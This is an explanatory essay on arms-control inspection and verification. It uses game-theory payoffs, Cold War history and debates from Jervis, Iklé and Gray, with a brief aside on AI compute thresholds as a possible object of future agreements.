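# Inspection and verification in arms agreements: what they assure, what warning they give, and what they cannot guarantee

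## Why states that want restraint may still arm, and what inspection is

Arms control limits, by agreement, the weapons that states build, keep or deploy. In an inspection, a state that has joined such an agreement lets outsiders onto its territory to see whether it is complying. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, count eight nuclear agreements that the United States signed with Moscow, five with the Soviet Union before its collapse in 1991 and three with Russia between 1993 and 2010. Under the early agreements, each side watched the other from outside, mostly by satellite. Since the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the treaties have also required the two sides to exchange data, notify each other of changes and admit inspectors. The International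 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects many more states, to check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. It applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Even when two governments both want fewer weapons, they often don't build fewer. The usual explanation is the security dilemma.

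*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the best-known statement of this idea. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each has to look after itself, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. In private life, people can mostly protect themselves without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows.

Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain lived on imports and needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Such a fleet could also raid a coast, stop another country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy of its own, Britain objected that such a navy could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would open Britain to conquest by the German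 army, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British view was half right. The German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain. But the British tended to overlook, as the Germans did not, that in any quarrel the British fleet could cut Germany off from its colonies and overseas trade, which made it a threat even if Britain intended no harm.

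The Anglo-German rivalry isn't a clear case of a security dilemma, and Jervis himself blames much of the enmity on Germany's badly chosen policy. Clear cases may be hard to find. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, warns that behaviour alone rarely shows whether a security dilemma exists, because a state may commit the same hostile act from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Historians still argue about 1914 even with access to the archives, which governments judging a rival at the time don't have.

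Not every state that negotiates wants mutual restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes a long tradition of negotiating limits to gain an advantage, including the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan between the wars. The security dilemma explains why states that would be content to leave things as they are may still arm against each other. It does not explain how to tell whether a given rival is such a state, which is usually the harder question.

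### The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory helps explain how two states can miss an outcome that both would like. Each state, A or B, either cooperates (disarms or keeps to a limit) or defects (arms). There are four possible outcomes: both cooperate; both defect, which means an arms race and a higher risk of war; A exploits B by arming while B holds back; or B exploits A in the same way.

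The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, but a hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets the rabbit and leaves the rest with nothing. All of them prefer stag to rabbit. In both tables below, 1 is a state's best outcome and 4 its worst, and each cell lists A's ranking first.

| Stag Hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
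| **A defects** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The tables differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. In the Stag Hunt, each state most prefers joint restraint, and its only reason to arm is fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state most prefers to be armed while the other is not, so it has a reason to arm even when it feels safe.

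Some invented numbers show how confident a state must be in the other side's cooperation before restraint makes sense. In the Stag Hunt, let joint restraint be worth 4 to A, exploiting B worth 3, an arms race 2, and being exploited 0. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will cooperate. Cooperating then has an expected value of 4p for A, and defecting has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A should expect to do better by cooperating only if p is above two-thirds. If being exploited means conquest, and is worth −6 instead of 0, the expected value of cooperating falls to 4p − 6(1 − p), and p must exceed eight-ninths. A still prefers joint restraint to every other outcome, but it now has more to lose if B defects. Jervis makes the same point with a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today. He is likely to chase the rabbit even if he loves venison and trusts his companions.

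In the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs of 4 and 3 are swapped, so cooperating is worth 3p and defecting 2 + 2p, which is larger whatever p is. If the game is played once, even certainty that the other side has disarmed gives A no reason for restraint, because A can arm and win. If the game goes on indefinitely, a state that cheats today stands to lose the benefits of later cooperation. Jervis argues that one can then analyse the game much like the Stag Hunt, since each side would give up the power to defect if the others had to give it up too.

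Officials sometimes reason this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have wasted a good deal of money, but Britain would be no worse off. Britain should therefore build. The memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

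On this account, three kinds of change make joint restraint more likely. The first increases the benefits of cooperation or reduces the harm to a state that is cheated. The second reduces the gain from cheating or makes an arms race more harmful to both sides. The third raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, and this is the one inspection affects most directly.

### Cheating now and hostility later

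That expectation mixes two fears, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the other untouched.

One fear is that the other side is already secretly breaking the agreement it signed. This fear is often reasonable. Germany and Japan both cheated on their arms control commitments between the wars, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes. But a secret shipyard already exists, with walls, workers and deliveries of steel, so somebody with the right access could in principle find it.

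The other is the fear of later hostility. A state may keep the agreement today and intend to go on keeping it, yet turn dangerous in ten years, and inspectors cannot detect a decision that nobody has made yet. Jervis lists this among the difficulties that international politics adds to the Stag Hunt. However committed leaders are to the existing order, they cannot bind themselves or their successors to it, because people change their minds, new leaders come to power, values shift, and new opportunities and dangers arise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Jervis added in 2001 that a state faces the same problem when it tries to reassure others, since even if it is sure of its own good intentions, it cannot credibly guarantee that it will keep them.

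France after the First World War shows how even a peaceful state can cause this fear. It had promised to protect allies in eastern Europe, which required being ready to attack Germany. Nothing could guarantee that France would never want to expand, so a French army capable of keeping that promise was a potential danger to Germany whatever France intended at the time. Jervis concedes that the example is largely hypothetical, because France had no intention of honouring its commitments once Germany grew strong.

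Neither kind of reassurance can resolve some conflicts. If each of two states feels safe only with a larger army than the other's, no pair of armies will satisfy both, even if they agree in principle to forgo any advantage. Jervis calls the general condition a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but technology, shifting power or their own demands prevent them from achieving it.

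### The vocabulary of checking

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Verification means judging, from that information and other evidence, whether the party is keeping the agreement. People often use the words interchangeably, but the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* makes the same distinction and adds that the judgment is political.

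A dispute of the 1980s shows the difference between monitoring and verification. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles. It required the two superpowers to put large early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward, so that the radars could not guide a nationwide defence. In the early 1980s American monitoring detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, away from the periphery. Verification was the next step, in which the United States concluded that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet Union contested this, claiming that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. No court or agency could rule on the dispute. Under the American treaties with Moscow, as Podvig and Woolf explain, each state assessed the evidence for itself and then took its complaint to a joint commission. Many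 smaller countries have no satellites and few analysts, and rely on international organisations for much of this work.

Podvig and Woolf write that no treaty has a perfect verification system, and that from the 1970s the two governments aimed only to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset it. This standard is known as adequate verification. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, used it to defend the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate, promising "high confidence, not perfect confidence". The standard was not based on smaller violations, though these still mattered politically, and either government would probably have demanded an explanation for them.

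National technical means are monitoring tools that a state operates without the other side's help, such as satellites that photograph missile silos. Inspection needs the inspected state's consent, because it usually puts people or instruments on that state's territory. That consent can be limited. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States drew up and which has no legal force, includes an arrangement called perimeter-portal continuous monitoring. Foreign staff or remote sensors watch the fence and gates of a plant around the clock and normally check whatever goes in or out, but they normally have no right to go inside.

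A declared activity is one that a state has reported to the inspectors, such as running a research reactor on the list it gives to the IAEA. Undeclared activities and material are those it should have reported but did not. The IAEA had been inspecting for about twenty years, mostly at declared sites, when it uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991. Its annual findings now distinguish between the declared and the undeclared. For some states it draws the "broader conclusion", which means it has found no indication that anyone diverted declared material, misused a declared facility or kept undeclared material or activities, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2024 the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had accepted both its full safeguards and an additional protocol giving it wider access. For 61 others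 it could vouch only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. Even the broader conclusion does not prove that a state has nothing undeclared.

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and moving to the forbidden capability as fast as possible. A state might run a declared uranium enrichment plant under inspection for years, then expel the inspectors and use the same machines to make material for a bomb. Speed matters more here than secrecy, so the key measure is warning time, the interval between when others detect the violation and when it gives the violator a usable advantage.

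Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by agreement treat computing power, or compute, roughly as nuclear agreements treat uranium. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would, at full speed for 100 days, carry out about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips would need 200 days. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a developer must declare a training run, open it to inspection or not carry it out.

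There are three views on what inspection can do for states caught in a security dilemma. Jervis holds that it makes restraint possible because it eases the fear that the other side is cheating now and gives some warning if that side later turns hostile. A second view is that detecting a violation makes a state safer only if it can and will act on what it finds. The third is that inspection exposes too much, because access good enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise may also show a rival where that state is weak.

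## The case for inspection: reassurance now and warning later

Jervis devotes only three sentences of his 1978 article to inspection. He writes that it can ease the security dilemma "when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to". This condition holds in the Stag Hunt, where states have no reason to arm except fear. It also holds in a Prisoner's Dilemma that goes on indefinitely, since a state may hold back for as long as its rival does. It does not hold when a state would arm whatever the others did. Inspectors might still expose that state's preparations, but there would be no shared wish for restraint to protect.

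Mistakes about whether the condition holds can do great harm. Jervis gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. The British were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but Germany was not, and the policy helped to bring on disaster.

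Where the condition does hold, inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. If inspectors visit a missile base and find the number of missiles its owner declared, other states have less reason to fear that the owner is already cheating. A government that decides five years from now to break out of the agreement will still have to build or move something, and its neighbours should find out sooner with inspectors in place. States arm partly against dangers they cannot yet see, so a state that expects warning can put off some of that arming.

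Jervis also acknowledges that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not later develop aggressive intentions and the military means to act on them. Inspection can only meet "a significant part of the felt need to protect oneself against future threats". He writes of a felt need because governments act on the vulnerability they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. He supports his claim about inspection by argument alone, without citing any inspection system as evidence.

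Jervis's point about warning depends on an earlier one, that the harm a state would suffer if exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor reveal its aims before stopping it, because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong powers all around it and would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor's aims were clear, so it reacted to every disturbance. Britain had extra time largely because of its geography. Inspection can give a state some extra time by agreement, though Jervis does not put it in quite those words.

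### How warning reduces the trust a state needs

The invented Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier were 4 for joint restraint, 3 for exploiting the other side, 2 for an arms race and 0 for being exploited. With those payoffs, state A should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that B will cooperate is above two-thirds. Suppose that inspectors would report B's cheating early enough for A to rebuild most of its forces before B could use its advantage. A still loses something because it starts late, but being exploited is now worth 1.5 instead of 0. If p is the chance that B cooperates, cooperating has an expected value of 4p + 1.5(1 − p) and defecting has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p). Cooperating is better when p is above one-third, so A can now sensibly cooperate even if it thinks B is somewhat more likely to cheat than not.

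In general, if being exploited is worth s, A needs p to be above (2 − s)/(3 − s).

| Value to A of being exploited | Chance of B cooperating that A needs |
|---|---|
| −6 (conquest) | 8/9 |
| 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 1.9 | 1/11 |

At a value of 2, being cheated is no worse than an arms race, and A needs almost no confidence in B. But a little warning does little to reduce the confidence A needs when its survival is at stake. If warning turns conquest into a serious loss, raising the value from −6 to 0, the required chance falls only from 89 to 67 per cent.

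Inspection usually runs both ways, so it also reduces what A could gain by cheating B. If A's payoff from cheating falls from 3 to 2.5, and its payoff from being cheated is 1.5, cooperating is worthwhile for A even if the chance that B will cooperate is only one in four.

Governments often disagree about how much they could safely lose. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Military technology matters too, because when attacking is easier than defending, a state cannot safely wait for clear evidence. The war could be over before its new weapons reached the army.

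Reassurance works differently, by raising p itself. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is cheating, and inspectors would catch a cheat 60 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, A should put the chance that B is complying at 0.5/0.7, or about 71 per cent, which is enough for restraint even without warning. If A had initially put the chance of compliance at only 10 per cent, the same clean report would raise it to about 22 per cent. Inspection of this quality can therefore settle A's doubts only if they are moderate to begin with.

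Suspicion may be even harder to reduce than this arithmetic suggests. *The politics of verification*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in the 1980s, describes an experiment with students in which each supervisor could watch one worker closely but not the other. Both workers did the same amount of work. When asked which one needed closer watching, nearly all the supervisors chose the one they had been watching, because he might have been working only under supervision. SIPRI infers that more intrusive inspection between hostile states can deepen their distrust. A laboratory experiment with students is weak evidence about governments, but a clean record under inspection is still better evidence of how a state behaves while others are watching than of what it wants. A can benefit from the warning that inspection gives even if it never comes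 to trust B.

### How quickly inspectors must find a violation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each side would rather exploit the other than cooperate, so reassurance alone isn't enough. Cheating must also leave the cheater worse off than cooperating would, and whether it does depends on how long the cheater can benefit before the other side finds out.

Let exploiting the other side be worth 5 a month, joint restraint 3, and an arms race 1. Suppose detection takes L months, and that the victim then ends cooperation for good. Governments usually value a benefit today above the same benefit later, so let a benefit one month away count for d times as much as one today, where d is a number below 1 called the discount factor. A state that complies receives 3 every month. A state that cheats receives 5 a month for L months and 1 a month from then on. Added up over an unlimited future, these come to:

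- complying: 3/(1 − d)
- cheating: (5 − 4d^L)/(1 − d)

Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^L, which means d^L ≥ 1/2. If d is 0.9, then 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, so compliance is worthwhile only if the delay is no longer than about six and a half months.

That result is sensitive to the assumptions. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 a month is impatient, valuing a benefit a year away at only 28 per cent of what it would be worth today. At 0.99 a month, the permissible delay grows to 69 months, nearly six years. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks the agreement will collapse anyway, discounts the future heavily, so inspectors must catch him sooner. The permissible delay also shortens if exploiting the other side is worth more. If it is worth 9 a month instead of 5, d^L must be at least 3/4, and at a discount factor of 0.9 a month inspectors have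 less than three months to detect a violation.

Two assumptions matter even more. One is that the victim responds, which critics of inspection doubt. The other is that cheating yields only a monthly profit, which stops when the victim finds out. If the cheat can use the months before detection to gain a lasting advantage, such as an arsenal that nobody dares to challenge, the punishment never comes. Detection then has to come before the cheat can use that advantage, however patient the cheat is, and nuclear inspectors set their timetables with this in mind.

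SIPRI accepts that game theory can describe some decisions in an interesting way, but calls the simplifying assumptions "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems. The numbers above are not estimates, because nobody can measure a government's discount factor. They do show the direction of each variable's effect, and that the speed of detection can matter as much as its certainty.

### Splitting one large bargain into small ones

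Besides inspection, Jervis suggests, citing Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, that two states can break one large transaction into a series of smaller ones. Each state can then see at every step whether the other has cooperated, and it loses little if the other has not.

Suppose states A and B have 1,000 missiles each and agree to scrap them all. If they do it all at once and B cheats, A has no missiles and B has 1,000. Suppose instead that they scrap 100 at a time and each checks the other before going on. If B cheats in the first round, A still has 900 missiles to B's 1,000 and can stop. B has gained a 100-missile advantage but lost the other nine rounds of a bargain it wanted. Jervis thinks wars among states content with the status quo would be much more common if international politics were not usually a series of small transactions.

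The device still needs inspection, because it works only if each side can see what the other did in the previous round. It also gets weaker towards the end of a series. If B cheats in the tenth and final round, A is left with nothing, B has 100 missiles, and B has no later rounds to lose. If both sides foresee this, they have reason to worry in the ninth round too. States can avoid the problem by stopping well short of zero, or by having so much other business with each other that no round is really the last.

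### From danger signals to Wiesner's curve

American officials were asking for this kind of warning three decades before Jervis wrote. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to study international control of atomic energy. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that an effective plan had to provide "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" if a nation took steps towards atomic warfare, early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. The plan also had to leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if it failed. These requirements are close to Jervis's later concerns with timely warning and with keeping the loss tolerable for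 a state that others have cheated.

But the consultants did not think inspection alone could provide this. They concluded unanimously that a treaty which outlawed atomic weapons and relied only on inspection offered no prospect of security. Much of the work of making fuel for power is the same as that of making explosives for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant was for. The report cites an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The consultants doubted that qualified people would want such dreary work, and expected an agency that did no research of its own to fall behind those trying to evade it. They also recognised the security dilemma, writing that one nation's suspicion of another was a strong incentive to start its own secret programme.

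Their answer was to change the rule that inspectors would enforce. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, and no nation could do either. Inspectors would no longer have to work out why someone had opened a mine, because the mine itself would be illegal and a "red light". Interference with one of the authority's plants would be at least as clear a signal. Inspection would still be vital, but its task would be much narrower. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document is better known, bases the plan's security on preventing surprise use of atomic weapons. The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. The consultants' argument still applies to any agreement, because the amount of inspection needed depends on what the agreement forbids and how easily an outsider can recognise a breach.

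The American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946 also relied on stages. According to SIPRI, the United States would give up national control of its atomic work as each stage of international control took effect. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which a ban on the weapons would come first and methods of checking it would follow. A Soviet ambassador later compared the American approach to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Small steps reduce what the first side to move can lose, but the two sides still have to agree on which step comes first.

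Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, the aims became more modest. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, describes a State Department committee that Oppenheimer chaired in the early 1950s. The committee thought reliable international control was now impossible and unrestrained competition would be suicidal. It recommended limits that would leave neither side afraid of a sudden knock-out blow, with verification that would catch major violations without demanding more openness than Moscow could tolerate.

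Schelling and Morton Halperin developed this approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). As Gallagher summarises the book, they thought the risk of nuclear war depended less on the size of each arsenal than on its technical character. If both sides have forces that can survive an attack and strike back, a state gains little from a moderate violation. In the Stag Hunt table, secure forces raise s, so less inspection is needed. Schelling, Halperin and others in what Gallagher calls the Cambridge community argued that national technical means would be "adequate" for limited agreements, because they had only to deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent damage to national security. The case for warning therefore supports any monitoring that is fast enough, and states don't need inspectors for warning where satellites can provide it in time.

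Schelling and Halperin also treated compliance as a continuation of the negotiations. The parties would discuss what the rules meant, whether someone was breaking them and why, how to fix the problem, and what would follow if it continued. This differs from the repeated game above, in which one detected violation ends cooperation for good. A cheat who expects a discussion first has less to fear, but an honest mistake is also less likely to destroy the agreement.

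How much inspection an agreement needs also depends on how many weapons it leaves. The 1960 *Daedalus* special issue *Arms Control* included an essay on comprehensive arms limitation by Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser. Arms controllers named a curve after him that shows the need for inspection rising as the permitted arsenals shrink.

Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* assumes that an attacker would want two warheads for each target, to allow for failures and errors. If each side is allowed 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, a cheat needs 2,000 to attack all of the other side's missiles, so it has to build and hide another 1,000. If the limit is 50 missiles each, it needs to hide only 50. If the limit is zero, a single hidden weapon gives its owner a monopoly. Time concludes that the permitted forces should be large enough that only a violation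 too big to hide could overwhelm them. This is awkward for anyone who hopes for complete nuclear disarmament, because the last cuts require the most thorough inspection.

If states sought inspection mainly for warning, they should demand the most where cheating would hurt them most. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Trust but Quantify* by scoring the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score reflects, among other things, the number of mechanisms, inspectors' level of access and whether inspections start automatically. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons.

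There were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8, while Open Skies, an agreement on observation flights, scored 36.5. The highest score, 58.7, went to START I, a 1991 treaty that left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear warheads each, far from the end of Wiesner's curve where the need for inspection is greatest. The scores came out of a two-day research sprint, use weights the team chose itself, and measure what an agreement provides for, not how well its provisions worked. Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern mostly to politics. Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other, whereas agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks even when the weapons are just as dangerous. States facing a great danger may therefore need inspection but be unable to agree on it.

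### Why imperfect detection can be enough

According to SIPRI, American officials under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter defended the strategic arms treaties as meeting a standard of adequate verification. Supporters considered that standard good enough without certainty. Seymour Melman, introducing a report on inspection for disarmament, wrote that flawless reliability was unattainable and unnecessary for a workable system.

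One reason is that a cheat doesn't know whether he will be caught. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how little certainty deterrence may require. If the payoffs are still 5, 3 and 1 and the discount factor d is still 0.9, but a chance q of detection each month replaces the fixed delay, complying is worthwhile when q is at least (1 − d)/d, which is one in nine. At that rate inspectors would take nine months on average to find a violation, longer than the six and a half months allowed when the delay is fixed, because the cheat also risks being caught in the first month or two. Real governments may need more deterring than this. SIPRI considers whether a 30 per cent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test would deter a potential violator or whether the chance should be 90 per cent, and concludes that it depends on how hostile the parties are and what is at stake.

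Hiding a violation is also difficult, and it gets more difficult as the violation grows. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Congress that the Soviet Union faced a "double bind", because any cheating large enough to matter would be discovered in time for the United States to act, while cheating small enough to escape notice would have no military value and wouldn't be worth the political risk. SIPRI points out that a state secretly producing a nuclear explosive must then make weapons from it, provide missiles or aircraft to carry them, and fit them into its military plans. If each of five stages had a 30 per cent chance of exposure, and the chances were independent, the programme would have an 83 per cent chance of exposure. In practice they may not be independent, since a state that is good at hiding one stage is probably good at hiding the others.

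The last reason is time to respond. When both sides already have huge arsenals, a small violation takes years to make a difference. Under one proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives, monitoring was adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Such monitoring could miss about one tonne of weapon-grade plutonium a year, which SIPRI notes is enough for at least 1,000 new weapons annually. It is hard to see how that would have upset the balance between the superpowers, but Brown doubted that any president could call such monitoring adequate without ending up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

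Some critics wanted to pursue every violation, however small. They saw compliance as a measure of good faith and reasonably worried that tolerating minor breaches would invite larger ones. But more sensitive monitoring also produces more false alarms. Suppose the other side cheats in 5 per cent of the periods under review, and the monitors catch 90 per cent of real violations but wrongly report violations in 10 per cent of the honest periods. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false, and each false alarm could damage relations.

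Others argued that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. This is true by definition, as SIPRI observes, and no evidence could refute it. Inspectors can prove that a state has cheated but not that it has hidden nothing.

The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". Its officials wanted fewer ambiguous cases as well as timely warning of real threats. SIPRI thought the new word changed little and preferred a standard based on military significance. That standard is easiest to defend for large arsenals, where only a big breach matters. It helps much less when arsenals are near zero, or wherever a small secret programme could be decisive.

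During the hearings on the second strategic arms treaty, a senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that "it would depend upon the alternative offered". In arms control, the alternative to imperfect verification was usually no agreement, which would have left each side free to build the same weapons openly.

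## The case that detection is not security

Sceptics doubt that real governments would act once they found a serious violation. Harold Brown assumed that the United States would, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma above rests on the same assumption about the victim. Some sceptics add that inspection would not be enough even for a government ready to act, because inspectors see weapons rather than aims and cannot stop the balance of power from shifting.

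### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote the classic statement of the doubt about how states would respond to a detected violation. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He returned to the argument in "After Detection, What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. The main agreement under discussion was a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. Iklé wanted governments to study just as carefully how a violator might escape the penalty after being caught.

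Iklé thought a violator had several ways to escape punishment. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts Iklé's belief that the public had to find the evidence "authoritative and impartial" before it would support costly penalties. Evidence of a secret test might be a seismograph trace, which the accused can always blame on an earthquake. Roberts adds that other governments presumably find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many allies remained unpersuaded and concluded that they could not trust the Americans on such evidence.

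Iklé expected little from world opinion, partly because "memory is so short". The injured government might itself prefer to let the matter drop, because its other long-term policies would seem more important than answering a violation that had already succeeded. International organisations could help keep up the pressure, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

Allies may divide because a violation rarely threatens them all equally. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, think unequal stakes may be the most important cause of noncompliance. A ruler who believes his regime depends on a weapon will endure a lot to keep it, while the states opposing him may mostly want to resume trade.

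Iklé distinguished two sorts of military response. Restorative measures put the injured state back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming its own tests. They deter weakly, because a state caught cheating ends up no worse off than if it had never signed, and one that escapes detection comes out ahead. Iklé described the cheat's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With punitive measures, the injured state gives up on negotiated restraint and builds up its arms until the cheat is worse off than before. The injured state must then also spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice" and thought potential violators had to see that the injured state was clearly determined to make it.

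Deterrence depends heavily on the victim's response, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that, compared with complying, a state that cheats gains 10 if the violation goes undetected or unpunished, and loses 5 if the victim detects and punishes it. Let q be the chance of detection and r the chance that the victim punishes a violation it has detected, so that the overall chance of punishment is qr. Complying is better for the state only if 5qr is greater than 10(1 − qr), which means that qr must exceed two-thirds.

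If inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations and the victim punishes every one they catch, qr is 0.9, which is enough. If the victim punishes only half of the violations detected, qr falls to 0.45. Better inspection can't fix this, because even perfect detection would raise qr only to 0.5. If the victim limits itself to restorative measures, the cheater's loss is 0 instead of 5, and cheating has a positive expected value unless detection and response are both certain.

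Governments with proof of cheating may still fail to act, and Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, attributes much of this to democratic politics. When a government accuses the other side of violating a treaty it promoted, it must admit that its own policy has failed. It usually also has to ask for more military spending, and it may lose the next election. It may also fear destroying what is left of the agreement. Public opinion in the violating state may not help, because people there may support the violation, know nothing about it or have no influence over their rulers. An American administration that promises the Senate a firm response also cannot commit later administrations to it. The commitment problem therefore affects the states that enforce an agreement as well as those they inspect.

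By the 1980s, when Iklé was a senior Pentagon official, his question had reached the White House. In October 1983 William Clark wrote President Reagan a memorandum, *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, with a subject line that ended "So What?" In it he urged Reagan to read an article by Senator Wallop on what Soviet violations implied.

One remedy is to plan the response before signing. Koch and colleagues recommend that the United States decide in advance which violations are most likely and what it would do about each, though they concede that a government may not want to reveal that it is preparing for its partner to cheat. A proposal in War on the Rocks for verified limits on the use of AI chips would go further by having the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Such an agreement would leave less room for argument after a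 violation, but a later government might still be unwilling to carry out the penalty.

Inspection can also reduce what a violator gains by cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) includes this effect in its framework for judging inspections, alongside the chance of detection. If hiding from inspectors makes a secret programme smaller and slower, the gain of 10 in the example might fall to 4, and the chance of punishment needed for deterrence would fall from 67 to 44 per cent. A victim that detects 90 per cent of violations and punishes half of those it detects would then just deter cheating. Inspection can therefore make up for some reluctance to punish, but it cannot deter if the victim never punishes violations.

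By 2001 governments had many more ways to respond than Iklé had foreseen. Roberts lists special commissions, sanctions on particular companies, and a United Nations Security Council with formal duties under the main treaties. But he found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change in the offending state.

### Gray's paradox

Iklé's analysis could help a government that wanted to make agreements enforceable, but the strategist Colin Gray considered arms control itself unsound. In *House of Cards* (1992), which Koch and colleagues quote, he argued that arms control of any real value is "achievable only between states who do not need them". Two countries that have no wish to fight, such as the United States and Canada, can leave each other alone without a treaty. Two that expect to fight will each want forces that can win, so they will refuse limits that take those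 forces away, or sign and then look for an advantage. The hostility that makes limits desirable also prevents them, which Gray called the arms control paradox.

The dispute is partly about why wars happen. Jervis wrote in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, any theory of it must rest on a theory of the causes of war. Inspection can ease fear, but if states fight because one wants what the other has, accurate information about weapons does not remove the cause of the conflict.

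Trachtenberg (2025) applies Gray's argument to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. The United States wants to keep the existing international order, which its officials describe as stability. In Trachtenberg's view, Russia and China want to overturn that order and are building up their nuclear forces to do so, so an agreement meant to provide stability offers them nothing they want. He recalls Reagan's remark that "we're armed because we mistrust each other", not the other way round.

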